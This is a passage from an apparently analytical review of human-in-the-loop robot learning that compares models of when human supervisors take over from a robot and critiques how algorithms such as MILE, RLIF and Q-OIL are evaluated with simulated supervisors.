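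As in the performance-difference identity, the shortfall is a sum of value gaps. If nothing is random and the only reward comes at the goal, the gap at step $i$ is $g_i = V^*(s_i) - \gamma V^*(s_{i+1})$. Solving for the later value and repeating the substitution $k$ times gives

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) = (\gamma^{-k} - 1)\,V^*(s_{t-k}) - \sum_{i=t-k}^{t-1} \gamma^{-(t-i)}\, g_i$$

The first term on the right is the rise in value that $k$ perfect steps would have produced. The second is the sum of the gaps, with earlier gaps weighted slightly more. For the idle robot, both terms are 0.13 after 30 steps, so progress is zero.

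Low progress therefore means that the recent gaps add up to a large total. The findings count against models such as RLIF and MILE, in which the supervisor reacts to the gap at a single step, but are compatible with a supervisor who keeps a running total. Zhu and colleagues already assume a rule of this general kind, in which the supervisor steps in once the accumulated error reaches a threshold that is low for a focused supervisor and high for a distracted one. They did not derive this rule from measurements of when people take over.

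The example also suggests caution about the first comparison, because the reference values came from trained networks, which are never exact. Errors of a few per cent would hide a one-step gap of 1%, but a drop that builds up over many steps would still be detectable. So some of the difference between the two measures may reflect how accurately the networks estimate each one, rather than what people attend to.

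### How well progress predicts a takeover

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into a rule for simulated supervisors. If progress over the last $k$ steps is below a threshold $\delta$, the supervisor takes over with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise with probability $\beta$. The rule has the same form as RLIF's, but $\delta$ applies to progress instead of the value gap. They tried every window $k$ from 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and chose the single pair that best predicted takeovers across all participants and tasks, which was $k = 9$ and $\delta = -0.158$.

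With $k = 1$, progress depends on a single gap, which is close to a one-step rule. The search included this option but selected a longer memory of nine steps.

The threshold is harder to reconcile with Teegavarapu and colleagues' statement that people intervene when progress stalls, because a robot at a standstill has a progress of zero, which is above −0.158. The fitted condition holds only when the value has dropped substantially. In the example, the robot would have to go from 100 steps away from the goal to about 156 within nine steps, as it might if it dropped the object it was carrying. By the formula above, the gaps would have to add up to about 0.19, but over nine idle steps they add up to only 0.035. The plotted runs suggest that a standstill may well prompt people to step in, but a standstill alone does not meet the fitted condition.

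Part of the reason may be that the rule makes a takeover only 1.6 times as likely when value drops, given the published settings of 0.599 for $\alpha$ and 0.377 for $\beta$. Both settings are far above the share of steps at which people were in control, about a fifth, so neither can be a simple per-step rate from the recordings.

The researchers compared three rules on held-out human data. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted. The random rule predicts takeovers at the same rate that people made them. The last two columns scale the results to 1,000 steps with 84 takeovers, the rate that the random rule implies.

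| Rule | Precision | Recall | Steps flagged | Takeovers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 | 84 | 7 |
| Action much worse than the best one | 0.114 | 0.449 | 331 | 38 |
| Drop in value over nine steps | 0.175 | 0.606 | 290 | 51 |

The one-step rule flags a third of all steps and catches 45% of the takeovers, while flagging as many steps at random would catch a third. The progress rule is clearly better because it flags fewer steps and catches more takeovers.

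It is still a poor predictor. Of the 290 steps it flags, 239 have no takeover, and it misses 33 of the 84 takeovers that occur. Some of these errors may be near misses, since step-by-step scoring counts a flag two steps early as wrong. But the timing of takeovers evidently depends mostly on factors that neither rule includes.

The exact figures are uncertain for two reasons. The researchers describe tuning $k$ and $\delta$ on held-out data, and if they used the same recordings for the final comparison, the progress rule may have had an advantage. The 8.4% takeover rate also does not match the 20% of steps under human control, so the rate in the table must either cover only some of those steps or come from recordings with fewer of them.

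### Corrections that are worse than the robot's action

A takeover should improve on what the robot was about to do. In the same study, the human's action had a higher reference value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The phrase "of corrections" could refer to every step a person controlled or only to the first step of each takeover. Only the first step directly reflects the decision to take over. Later steps include moments when the person was repositioning the arm, so a low share among them would show clumsy control rather than a mistaken decision.

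RLIF's randomness could produce such a figure, but it cannot also explain why Teegavarapu and colleagues found almost no difference in the ratio of action values between takeovers and other steps. Suppose a supervisor follows RLIF's rule exactly, with $\beta$ = 0.95, and the robot commits a fault at one step in twenty. Takeovers after a fault then make up 0.05 × 0.95 of all steps, and takeovers without a fault make up 0.95 × 0.05, so half of all takeovers occur without a fault. But faults would be present at the other half of takeovers and at only about 0.3% of the steps without a takeover, so the ratio of action values would differ sharply between takeovers and other steps.

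The corrections were also poor as demonstrations. The researchers converted action values into steps to the goal, then scored each action by dividing the steps remaining after it by the steps remaining after the best action, so a perfect score is 1. Human demonstrations of the whole task averaged 1.91, and corrections averaged 3.16. This ratio exaggerates delays near the end of a task, where finishing in three steps instead of one scores 3, but that applies to the demonstrations too.

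A second measure covered each takeover from start to end. In 83% of takeovers, the robot approached the goal more slowly than it would have under the reference policy. In 30%, it was further from the goal at the end than at the start.

Some of these corrections may have been better than they look. The robots' final policies often preferred different actions from the supervisors', although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that the supervisors and the policies used different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A reference policy that has learned to grasp from the right gives a low value to the first movements toward a grasp from the left, even if the person would have completed it. The negative gaps would then reflect a mismatch between the person's values and the reference values.

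The rest probably reflects the difference between judging a task and doing it, which Luo and colleagues used as the basis for RLIF. A person can see that a robot arm is making no progress and still control it badly with the 3D mouse. This is a problem for MILE, which derives the supervisor's judgement from their skill, and for proxy value propagation, which treats every human action as a good example.

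### The participants and their instructions

According to the description of the procedure, participants stepped in when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or saw it "making insufficient progress". If their instructions used similar words, they had more or less been asked to follow a progress rule, and the study would mainly show that they followed instructions. A study that gave participants no criterion would be better evidence of when people choose to take over.

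The participants were also few and experienced, and the arm always started in the same pose with the goal in the same place. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) suggests that experience matters. It reports how people explained their decisions after supervising a robot that explored an area by itself. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or failing to make progress. An experienced operator said they gave the robot time to explore, then stepped in because its route was inefficient, which is closer to comparing the robot's behavior with a better alternative. Some novices moved toward that criterion as they went on, and one participant gave the robot a certain amount of time to solve a problem before intervening.

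These are people's own accounts, which may not match what they did. Like the timing data, they indicate that waiting is common, and they come from a different kind of robot and task.

### MILE's ten-person study

Korkmaz and Bıyık found more support for the gap rule. They recruited ten people, aged 20 to 28, for the block-fitting task from their real-robot test. Each participant practised with the controls and watched three attempts by the initial policy to learn what the robot could do. Participants then supervised five attempts in one experiment, and five rounds of two attempts in another, with the robot retrained after each round. Nobody told them how often to intervene, and they were in control about 30% to 40% of the time.

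In MILE's model, a takeover becomes more likely as the supervisor's expected advantage over the robot grows. The model predicted takeovers more accurately than either a baseline that always predicted no takeover or a neural network that learned to classify steps from the earlier rounds.

When people intervene at 30% to 40% of steps, always predicting no takeover is right 60% to 70% of the time. MILE did better than that. The neural network was a weak comparison because it had data from only eight attempts before the last of the five rounds. Neither alternative used the robot's recent progress, so the study did not test the gap rule against the explanation that Teegavarapu and colleagues favour.

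MILE adjusts its policy and its mental model until the value gap between them reproduces the recorded takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead took their values from a policy trained on the task reward, without reference to when people stepped in. If people tend to step in near the hole, MILE's training can produce a large gap there, whatever their reason for stepping in. Good predictions therefore show that takeovers depend on the state in a way the model can learn, but not that people compared two action values.

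MILE's success was measured by accuracy and the progress rule's by precision and recall, so their numbers are also not comparable. Accuracy counts all correct predictions, including the many that no takeover will happen. On the data from the eight-person study, the progress rule would be about 73% accurate, with 239 false alarms and 33 misses in 1,000 steps, while always predicting no takeover would be 92% accurate.

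The tasks may have called for different behaviour as well. Passing a block through a tight hole can go wrong in one movement, and the participants had just seen how the robot usually moves. The arm in the other study was exploring by trial and error, so a single bad action was normal and was weak evidence of whether it would succeed. A supervisor could sensibly react at once in the first case and wait in the second.

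Most of the participants' ratings described the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate, and Korkmaz and Bıyık also cite these ratings as a sign that the model mirrors human interventions. Like the policy's success in the real-robot test, the ratings are weak evidence for the takeover model. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, object that MILE's evaluation does not establish whether the model reflects how people decide. This is slightly harsh, because the user study did check the model's predictions on real people, but they are right that the evaluation does not establish why people took over.

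Their own approach uses a network, rather than a single rule, to predict when a person will correct the robot. Its input is the robot's whole movement so far, described by seven features, including distance from the goal, directness and how closely the movement matches an efficient one. They found that the timing of a correction, even if no simple threshold accounts for it, helps a robot infer early on where the person wants the arm to go, but adds little about the finer constraints of the task.

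### How a value comparison can produce waiting

A person who waits before stepping in may still be comparing values at every moment, if those values depend on what the person has learned from watching. Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) model this in *When Bayesians take over* for parents who watch a child struggle with a task. In robotics, Teegavarapu and colleagues cite the model in support of their progress rule.

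In the model, the child succeeds at each attempt with a fixed probability that the parent does not know. The parent starts with a belief about this probability and lowers their estimate after every failure. Letting the child continue takes time but may end in success. Taking over is certain to finish the task, but the reward is smaller because the child has not done it alone. The parent takes over as soon as doing so is worth more than letting the child continue.

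Suppose a parent values the child's success at 10 and finishing the task for the child at 6, and each further attempt subtracts 0.9. One more attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success times the extra 4 points exceeds 0.9, so the chance must be above 22.5%. A parent who at first considers every success rate equally likely estimates a 50% chance of success. That estimate falls to 33% after one failure, 25% after two and 20% after three, so the parent steps in after the third failure.

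The child's three mistakes are identical, so a rule based only on the latest action could not explain why the parent reacted to the last one. The parent compares values with a margin of zero throughout, but their belief changes, and that belief summarizes the history in a single number. MILE's mental model could do the same if it were updated as the supervisor watched, which is one of the extensions that Korkmaz and Bıyık propose.

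To test the model, Shachnai and colleagues observed 60 parents whose four- and five-year-old children were putting on hockey clothes for the first time. They counted how many of the task's 11 parts each parent completed for the child. Parents took over more when they considered the child less capable. They also took over more when the part was harder, but only if they had a low opinion of their child's ability. They took over less if they had read a note saying that dressing teaches children useful skills.

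The experiment supports the idea that people weigh expected success against costs and rewards. It tests how long people wait before taking over less directly, because it measured whether a parent completed a part, not how many failed attempts came first. Parents also rated their child's ability after the task, so some may have given lower ratings because they had just helped a lot. Parents may also differ from other supervisors. The note about learning is still suggestive for robot training, where a supervisor who thinks the robot benefits from its own attempts may tolerate more of them even if they are no better.

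### A margin that depends on the robot's record

The third requirement was a steady margin, but the largest experiment on it found that the margin varied. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people each watched a robot arm place coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times. They could push the arm toward the right hole whenever they chose. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and in 75% for the others. The researchers also varied how the arm moved. Efficient motion took a short path to the goal, legible motion exaggerated the path to make the goal obvious early, and illegible motion disguised the goal.

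The participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact it followed a fixed plan, so differences in its responses could not affect the results.

| Measure | Weak robot (25% success) | Strong robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Path remaining at correction, efficient motion | 5% | 14% |
| Path remaining at correction, legible motion | 4% | 16% |
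| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People corrected the strong robot earlier, when its movement had diverged less from the right goal. They let the weak robot go almost to the end. Wang and colleagues had predicted the reverse because they expected people to trust a capable robot and give it more time. They now suggest that a strong record raises expectations, so people correct the robot at any sign of error, while they give a weak robot the benefit of the doubt. Effort may also have mattered, because the weak robot needed correcting three times as often.

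The result fits poorly with MILE's account of trust. In MILE, a supervisor who expects good actions from the robot sees a small value gap and does not take over. Here, people interfered more with the successes of the strong robot, even though they had reason to expect good actions from it. This would be consistent with MILE only if the cost $c$, which MILE treats as a constant, were lower for the strong robot.

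The total number of takeovers can hide such a shift. The rates in the table imply that people corrected about 67% of the weak robot's attempts and 32% of the strong one's. People tolerated more from the weak robot before each correction, but a researcher who saw only these totals might think they were stricter with it.

The same rates can be used to estimate how often an attempt fails when nobody steps in. In 100 attempts, the weak robot would fail 75 times, and people would let about 8 of those failures pass, along with 24 or 25 successes. About a quarter of its uncorrected attempts would therefore be failures, compared with about 1% for the strong robot. Wang and colleagues instead report 4.1% for the weak robot and 7.1% for the strong one, and advise against reading a lack of correction as approval when the robot is highly competent. Those two percentages do not fit the design and the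 other rates in the paper, so the advice is doubtful. By the arithmetic above, a lack of correction is much weaker evidence of success for the weak robot than for the strong one.

The timing differences are less certain than they appear because the analysis treated repeated attempts by the same person as independent. The rates of missed and needless corrections do not have that problem, but each combination of skill and motion had only ten people. The researchers also measured divergence from the correct goal, which is related to a value gap but not the same thing.

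No participant saw the robot improve, so the experiment doesn't directly test how people supervise a learner that gets better from round to round. If the effect carries over, the supervisor's margin would shrink as training proceeds, and by the tenth round they would take over at steps they had let pass in the first. Zhu and colleagues assumed the opposite in their experiments, where they asked supervisors to tolerate larger errors from better learners. The supervisor's standard can also change with practice. Wang and colleagues found that people missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

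### When the driver would not want their own driving

Drivers of ordinary assisted cars intervene for reasons that have little to do with mistakes. Schwager and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which people used a predictive cruise control on real roads and recorded why they had stepped in. Most often, they wanted a different speed when there was no other traffic. In one recording, the driver pressed the accelerator four times as the car slowed for two successive speed limits, and explained that they would have preferred to slow down later and more smoothly. The more often people made such voluntary corrections, the less satisfied they were with the system.

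These takeovers support the broad idea behind a gap rule, since drivers intervened because they wanted something better, even though the car was behaving acceptably. An absolute rule based on safety would not have predicted them.

A gap rule compares the car's action with what the supervisor would have done, but people may not want an assisted car to drive as they do. Schwager and colleagues report that some studies found that drivers prefer a style like their own, while two found that all drivers preferred a more defensive one. A driver who prefers a more defensive style might accept the car taking a bend more slowly than they would, and object if it copied them.

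Drivers also don't react to the recorded speed difference alone. Their corrections tend to come late and overshoot, and they regularly corrected the car in some curves but not in other, similar ones. That seems to contradict a steady margin, unless the curves differed in ways that mattered to the driver, such as a concealed driveway or a bad memory of the place. A gap rule can fit any such pattern if each curve can have its own value, known only to the driver, but then takeover data alone can't count for or against the rule.

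## What happens when algorithms are tested on simulated supervisors

Researchers usually use a program as the supervisor when they compare takeover algorithms, because people are slow to recruit and hard to keep constant. A person also improves with practice, so the last algorithm they supervise has an advantage over the first. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained each algorithm for a total of 80,000 steps under people and 900,000 steps under programs, with three runs of 100,000 steps on each of three tasks in simulation. A program also lets researchers change one trait of the supervisor and hold the rest fixed, as Spencer and colleagues did with strictness.

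Someone has to choose the rule for when a simulated supervisor takes over. If the algorithm being tested assumes that same rule, the test is partly circular.

### Programs that share the algorithm's assumption

EIL, MILE and RLIF were all tested on programs of this kind. In Spencer and colleagues' experiments, EIL learned faster than HG-DAgger when the supervisor was a program that applied a threshold to its own score, but more slowly when the supervisor was a person. The test with a person also used a physical car instead of a simulated one, so the supervisor may not be the only reason for the reversal.

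Korkmaz and Bıyık's simulated supervisors followed MILE's own formula. They also satisfied its assumption that supervisors know roughly what the robot will do, because their expectations came from a network trained to copy 100 runs of the robot's initial policy. The competing algorithms had to learn from the same supervisors.

RLIF also did better under a gap rule close to the one in its guarantee than under random takeovers. HG-DAgger's scores in Luo and colleagues' simulations show that the choice of takeover rule can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. With the strongest supervisor on the walking task, replacing the distance rule with random takeovers at a probability of 85% per step raised HG-DAgger's score from 54 to 113, slightly above RLIF's 109. With the middling supervisor on the pen task, the same change cut HG-DAgger's score from 60 to 29.

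Testing an algorithm on a simulated supervisor that behaves as the algorithm assumes is a reasonable check that it works when that assumption holds. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm beats its competitors, which may assume something else about the supervisor or nothing at all. To find out whether the choice of simulated supervisor affects the conclusions, researchers have to run the same algorithms with people and with several simulated supervisors.

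### Six algorithms under people and programs

After their study of when people take over, Teegavarapu and colleagues tested algorithms in a second experiment. Four participants each supervised six algorithms on two simulated robot-arm tasks, Lift and Can, for a total of 48 runs. A run lasted 8,000 steps on Lift and 12,000 on Can. One of the algorithms, the researchers' own Q-OIL, gives the learner a small bonus for the supervisor's actions. HIL is the plain form of human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning used in HIL-SERL, and BC+RL adds imitation of the supervisor's corrections to reinforcement learning.

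| Algorithm | Learns from success at the task | Imitates corrections | Bonus or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-OIL | Yes | Yes | Bonus on takeover steps |
| Q-OIL without imitation | Yes | No | Bonus on takeover steps |
| BC+RL | Yes | Yes | None |
| HIL | Yes | No | None |
| HG-DAgger | No | Yes | None |
| RLIF | No | No | Penalty on the step before a takeover |

Q-OIL did best with the participants. HG-DAgger learned to succeed some of the time, but Teegavarapu and colleagues think that imitating poor corrections held it back. RLIF and HIL failed to learn within the allotted steps, and HIL also required much more effort from the participants.

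HIL failed as well as RLIF, even though it makes no assumption about when people take over, so RLIF's failure is not specific evidence against the gap rule. Both might have succeeded with more training. On one task with a physical arm, the competing algorithms needed longer training to achieve any meaningful success. The ranking may therefore reflect how fast the algorithms learn more than how well they eventually perform.

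The researchers then replaced the participants with three programs. The first used a rule modelled on RLIF's, called action suboptimality, and took over when the robot's action was worth much less than the best one. The second took over at random, at the same rate as the participants. The third used the progress rule, which makes a takeover more likely after a drop in value over nine steps. Once in control, all three used the same partly trained policy, which succeeded about 50% to 70% of the time. They kept control for a period drawn from the lengths of the recorded human takeovers, excluding the longest quarter.

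For each program, the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate and compared the result with the ranking under people. They used Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of algorithms and $d_i$ is the number of places by which algorithm $i$ differs between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. The progress rule scored 1.0, so it put all six algorithms in the same order as the participants did. The rankings from action suboptimality and random takeovers both matched the human ranking less closely.

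The ranking of HG-DAgger and HIL depended on which program simulated the supervisor. HG-DAgger did better when action suboptimality triggered takeovers, and HIL did better when takeovers were random. A researcher comparing the two could therefore choose differently depending on the program.

Rankings can also depend on how well the supervisor acts after taking over. In a separate test, Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the policy that supplied the corrections. With a policy that always succeeded, most algorithms learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL had its largest lead when the policy succeeded only 42% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. A simulated supervisor that takes over at realistic moments but then acts perfectly could still make imitation look better than it would be with people.

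### How much a perfect match is worth

RLIF and HIL both failed with the participants, so their order at the bottom of the human ranking may mean little. If either order counts as a match, a random ranking of the six algorithms would match the human one with a probability of 1 in 360. Requiring the exact order lowers this to 1 in 720, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

The calculation also treats all 720 rankings as equally likely, although some of the algorithms are closely related. Q-OIL without its bonus is exactly BC+RL, and without either the bonus or imitation it is essentially HIL. If the bonus and imitation both help under a given supervisor, Q-OIL will beat the two versions that lack one of them, and both of those will beat HIL. Only 60 of the 720 rankings have this order, so a program's chance of matching the human ranking by luck could be much higher than 1 in 720.

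A better comparison is with the other two programs, which matched the human ranking less well. But with only six algorithms, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1.0 to 0.94. Moving one algorithm from fifth place to second, which pushes three others down a place each, lowers it from 1.0 to 0.66. One or two noisy success rates could therefore account for much of the difference between programs.

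The human ranking is uncertain too, because it is based on eight runs per algorithm. Four other people or two other tasks might have produced a different order. The researchers do not report how the ranking varied between participants, or whether participants knew which algorithm they were supervising.

The progress rule also had an advantage over the action-suboptimality rule. Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted the progress rule's settings to their earlier recordings of people, which came from the same collection of simulated tasks. They also took the random program's rate from human data, but describe no similar fitting for the action-suboptimality rule. A program that takes over more often also gives HG-DAgger more corrections to imitate, so the rankings may partly reflect how much help each program gave, not just when it gave it.

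Fitting a simulated supervisor to people is still sensible. The experiment gives some evidence that a rule fitted to one set of recordings can predict which algorithms will do well in another, at least on similar tasks. It does not show that the rule would work for a car, or for a person supervising a robot that already performs well.

The same researchers proposed both the progress rule and Q-OIL and drew on the same recordings for both, so they have an interest in a simulated supervisor under which Q-OIL does well. But the result is less circular than MILE's simulations, because Q-OIL also ranked first when people decided when to take over.

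Success rates with human and simulated supervisors can differ widely even when their rank correlation is perfect. If three algorithms succeed 90%, 50% and 10% of the time with people, and 90%, 88% and 86% with a simulated supervisor, the rank correlation is 1.0. Someone who had seen only the simulated results might choose the second algorithm because it was easier to run, without knowing how much worse than the first it would do with people.

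### A bonus for the supervisor's actions

Q-OIL, short for Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning, treats corrections as suggestions worth trying. It learns two estimates of action value, called critics. The task critic, $Q_{\text{TD}}$, learns only from the reward for completing the task. The optimistic critic, $Q_{\text{Opt}}$, adds a bonus $b$ to every step at which the supervisor was in control, but relies on the task critic for the value of everything that follows:

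$$Q_{\text{Opt}}(s,a) \approx r(s,a) + b\,\nu + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{TD}}(s',a')]$$

where $\nu$ is 1 if the supervisor was in control and 0 otherwise. The policy learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, and also imitates the corrections with a small weight. The second critic is there to keep the bonus from spreading backwards. With one critic, a bonus of 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.99, a mistake that led to a 20-step takeover could gain up to 0.45 in value, nearly half the reward for completing the task. With two critics, the bonus adds nothing to the target for the mistake.

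Teegavarapu and colleagues illustrated the problem on a 20-by-20 grid. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every square the learner had visited and the learner got stuck, but with two critics it reached the goal. On the robot-arm tasks, the two-critic version worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version failed when the bonus was large.

Q-OIL relies less on a takeover rule because it does not need the supervisor's reason for stepping in. EIL and MILE interpret the steps that the supervisor let pass, and RLIF penalizes the step just before a takeover, but Q-OIL does neither. If a takeover comes late or for no good reason, the learner still has a correction to try, and the task reward shows whether it was useful.

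Poor corrections can still mislead the robot, but only to a limited extent, because the bonus does not build up over several steps. If the robot is 100 steps from completing the task and the critics are accurate, a bonus of 0.025 can make a correction look better than an action that would finish up to about seven steps sooner. As takeovers become rarer, a smaller share of the training data includes the bonus, so its influence should fade.

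Q-OIL can do without a takeover rule because it gets information about the task from a reward for success, which EIL, MILE and RLIF do not need. When the task was to put a pen in a bowl, for example, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise success from camera images. The timing of takeovers still matters, because it determines which situations the supervisor can correct.

Tests on physical robots provide evidence for Q-OIL that does not depend on a simulated supervisor. In one test, a two-armed robot had to pick up a bottle and push it into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts after training with Q-OIL, and in none after training with BC+RL. The supervisor took over 17 times during the Q-OIL training and 36 times during the BC+RL training.

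### Testing under more than one rule

Running every algorithm under several takeover rules and reporting each result separately would make a test less dependent on any one rule. Pronovost and colleagues partly did this when they tested RIFT and RLIF under several rules, although only with programs as supervisors. If an algorithm came first only under the rule it assumes, the separate results would show readers that its lead might not carry over to people.

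Researchers who simulate users of chatbots have a similar problem. *EIBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests how language models manage a user's emotions, with other language models playing the user. The researchers used two simulated users, built from models by different developers, and found that each gave higher scores to the model it was built from. People also judged the models, and their ranking correlated at 0.82 with one simulator's ranking and 0.70 with the other's. For some comparisons of rankings, the researchers left out the model on which the simulator was based. The equivalent for robots would be to leave MILE out of a ranking produced by MILE's simulated people, and check whether the remaining algorithms keep their order under other rules.

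It would also help to know how well people agree with one another. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) measures this by scoring groups of real users against a separate group of real users, and it uses the 2.5th percentile of those scores as a cutoff. For takeovers, two groups of people could supervise the same algorithms. If the two groups' rankings of the algorithms had a correlation of only 0.8, there would be little reason to prefer a simulated supervisor that reached 1.0 with one group over one that reached 0.9.

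The people and tasks used to fit a simulated supervisor should also differ from those used to check it. Alongside the rankings, researchers would need to report success rates and their variation between runs, how often each simulated supervisor took over, and how well it acted once in control. The takeover rate matters for interpreting HG-DAgger's scores in Luo and colleagues' experiments, because a program that takes control with a probability of 85% at each step leaves the learner little time to act and gives HG-DAgger nearly full demonstrations.
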